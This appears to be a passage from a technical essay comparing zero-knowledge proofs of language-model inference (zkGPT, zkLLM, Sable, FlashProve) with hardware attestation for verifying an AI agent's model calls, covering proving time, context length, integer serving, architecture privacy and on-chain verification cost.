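In 2025, an agent designer had good reason to consider proofs of the tensor computation impractical. zkGPT, published that year, took 21.8 seconds to prove one inference of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. zkLLM had handled a model with 13 billion parameters a year earlier, but at its rate per parameter and token, the 40-call session with Qwen2.5-32B would have taken about 45 hours to prove. Sable proves the same session in 62 minutes, partly because it runs on a newer GPU. FlashProve covers a model with 400 billion parameters.

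Model size alone is therefore no longer a good reason to rely on attestation, and neither is price when a decision is worth thousands of dollars. Proofs also help providers whose chips GPU attestation doesn't cover. Song points out that it works only on certain confidential-computing hardware and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A proof is about the computed values, whatever machine produced them, so a provider could serve the integer model on one kind of chip and run the prover on another.

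Context length is still a strong argument for attestation, because an attested server can use whatever length the model supports. Sable's tests reached 16,384 tokens, using 72 of the GPU's 96 gigabytes, and ran out of memory at 32,768. Attestable also stops at about 16,000 tokens, though noze reports that the model it uses, Gemma 4 31B, accepts 256,000. By the formula above, one Sable proof at 256,000 tokens would take about 14 hours and cost about $36 if memory were unlimited, almost all of it for attention. Models in which most layers attend only to recent tokens would avoid much of this work.

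Floating-point serving also remains a problem for proofs. A provider that attests can keep its existing kernels, whereas FlashProve and Sable require it to serve an integer model to everyone who may later want a proof. This affects agents more than chat users because agents typically send long prompts and receive short replies, and the relative slowdown of Solberg's integer engine is largest when it processes prompts. It takes 1.30 seconds to process 4,096 tokens, compared with 0.46 for FP8. Attestable's post says it uses floating point for almost all operations, but noze notes that the post also describes converting the matrix products to 8-bit integers.

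Proving delays are now measured in seconds and minutes instead of hours. Proving one 4,096-token call on one GPU would still have to become about 46 times faster to finish in two seconds. Adding GPUs shortens the wait at the end of a session, but it helps an agent that must act after a single call only if the prover can split one proof across them.

Providers of closed models have another reason to prefer attestation, since a proof system can expose a model's architecture, as FlashProve does. Under Song's requirements, a proof that hides the architecture must not vary in size, arrival time or the way it fails with the number of layers or the form of attention. The current version of FlashProve-Next leaves hiding across different architectures for later work. An attested server can keep the architecture in a private configuration file and sign the file's hash, provided that the code outsiders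 inspect works for many architectures.

Even where a full proof is practical, the contract that controls the agent's money cannot yet use it easily. The contract needs a short proof that keeps the balance and the offers private, so the agent's zkVM would have to check each Sable proof internally. Each check takes about 4.2 million hash computations. At roughly 1,500 instructions per hash, a zkVM without a special circuit for this hash needs about 6.3 billion cycles, or an hour and three quarters at a million cycles per second. Checking a TEE's signature takes five seconds at the same speed. Solberg's planned recursion would remove most of this difference.

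For now, the office could spend most of the budget on the program proof and attestation, and pay for full proofs only on large orders or selected sessions. It would need an open model and someone to run the prover. Ticong reports that Anthropic describes the FlashProve repository as an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced plans to add it to its commercial Claude services.
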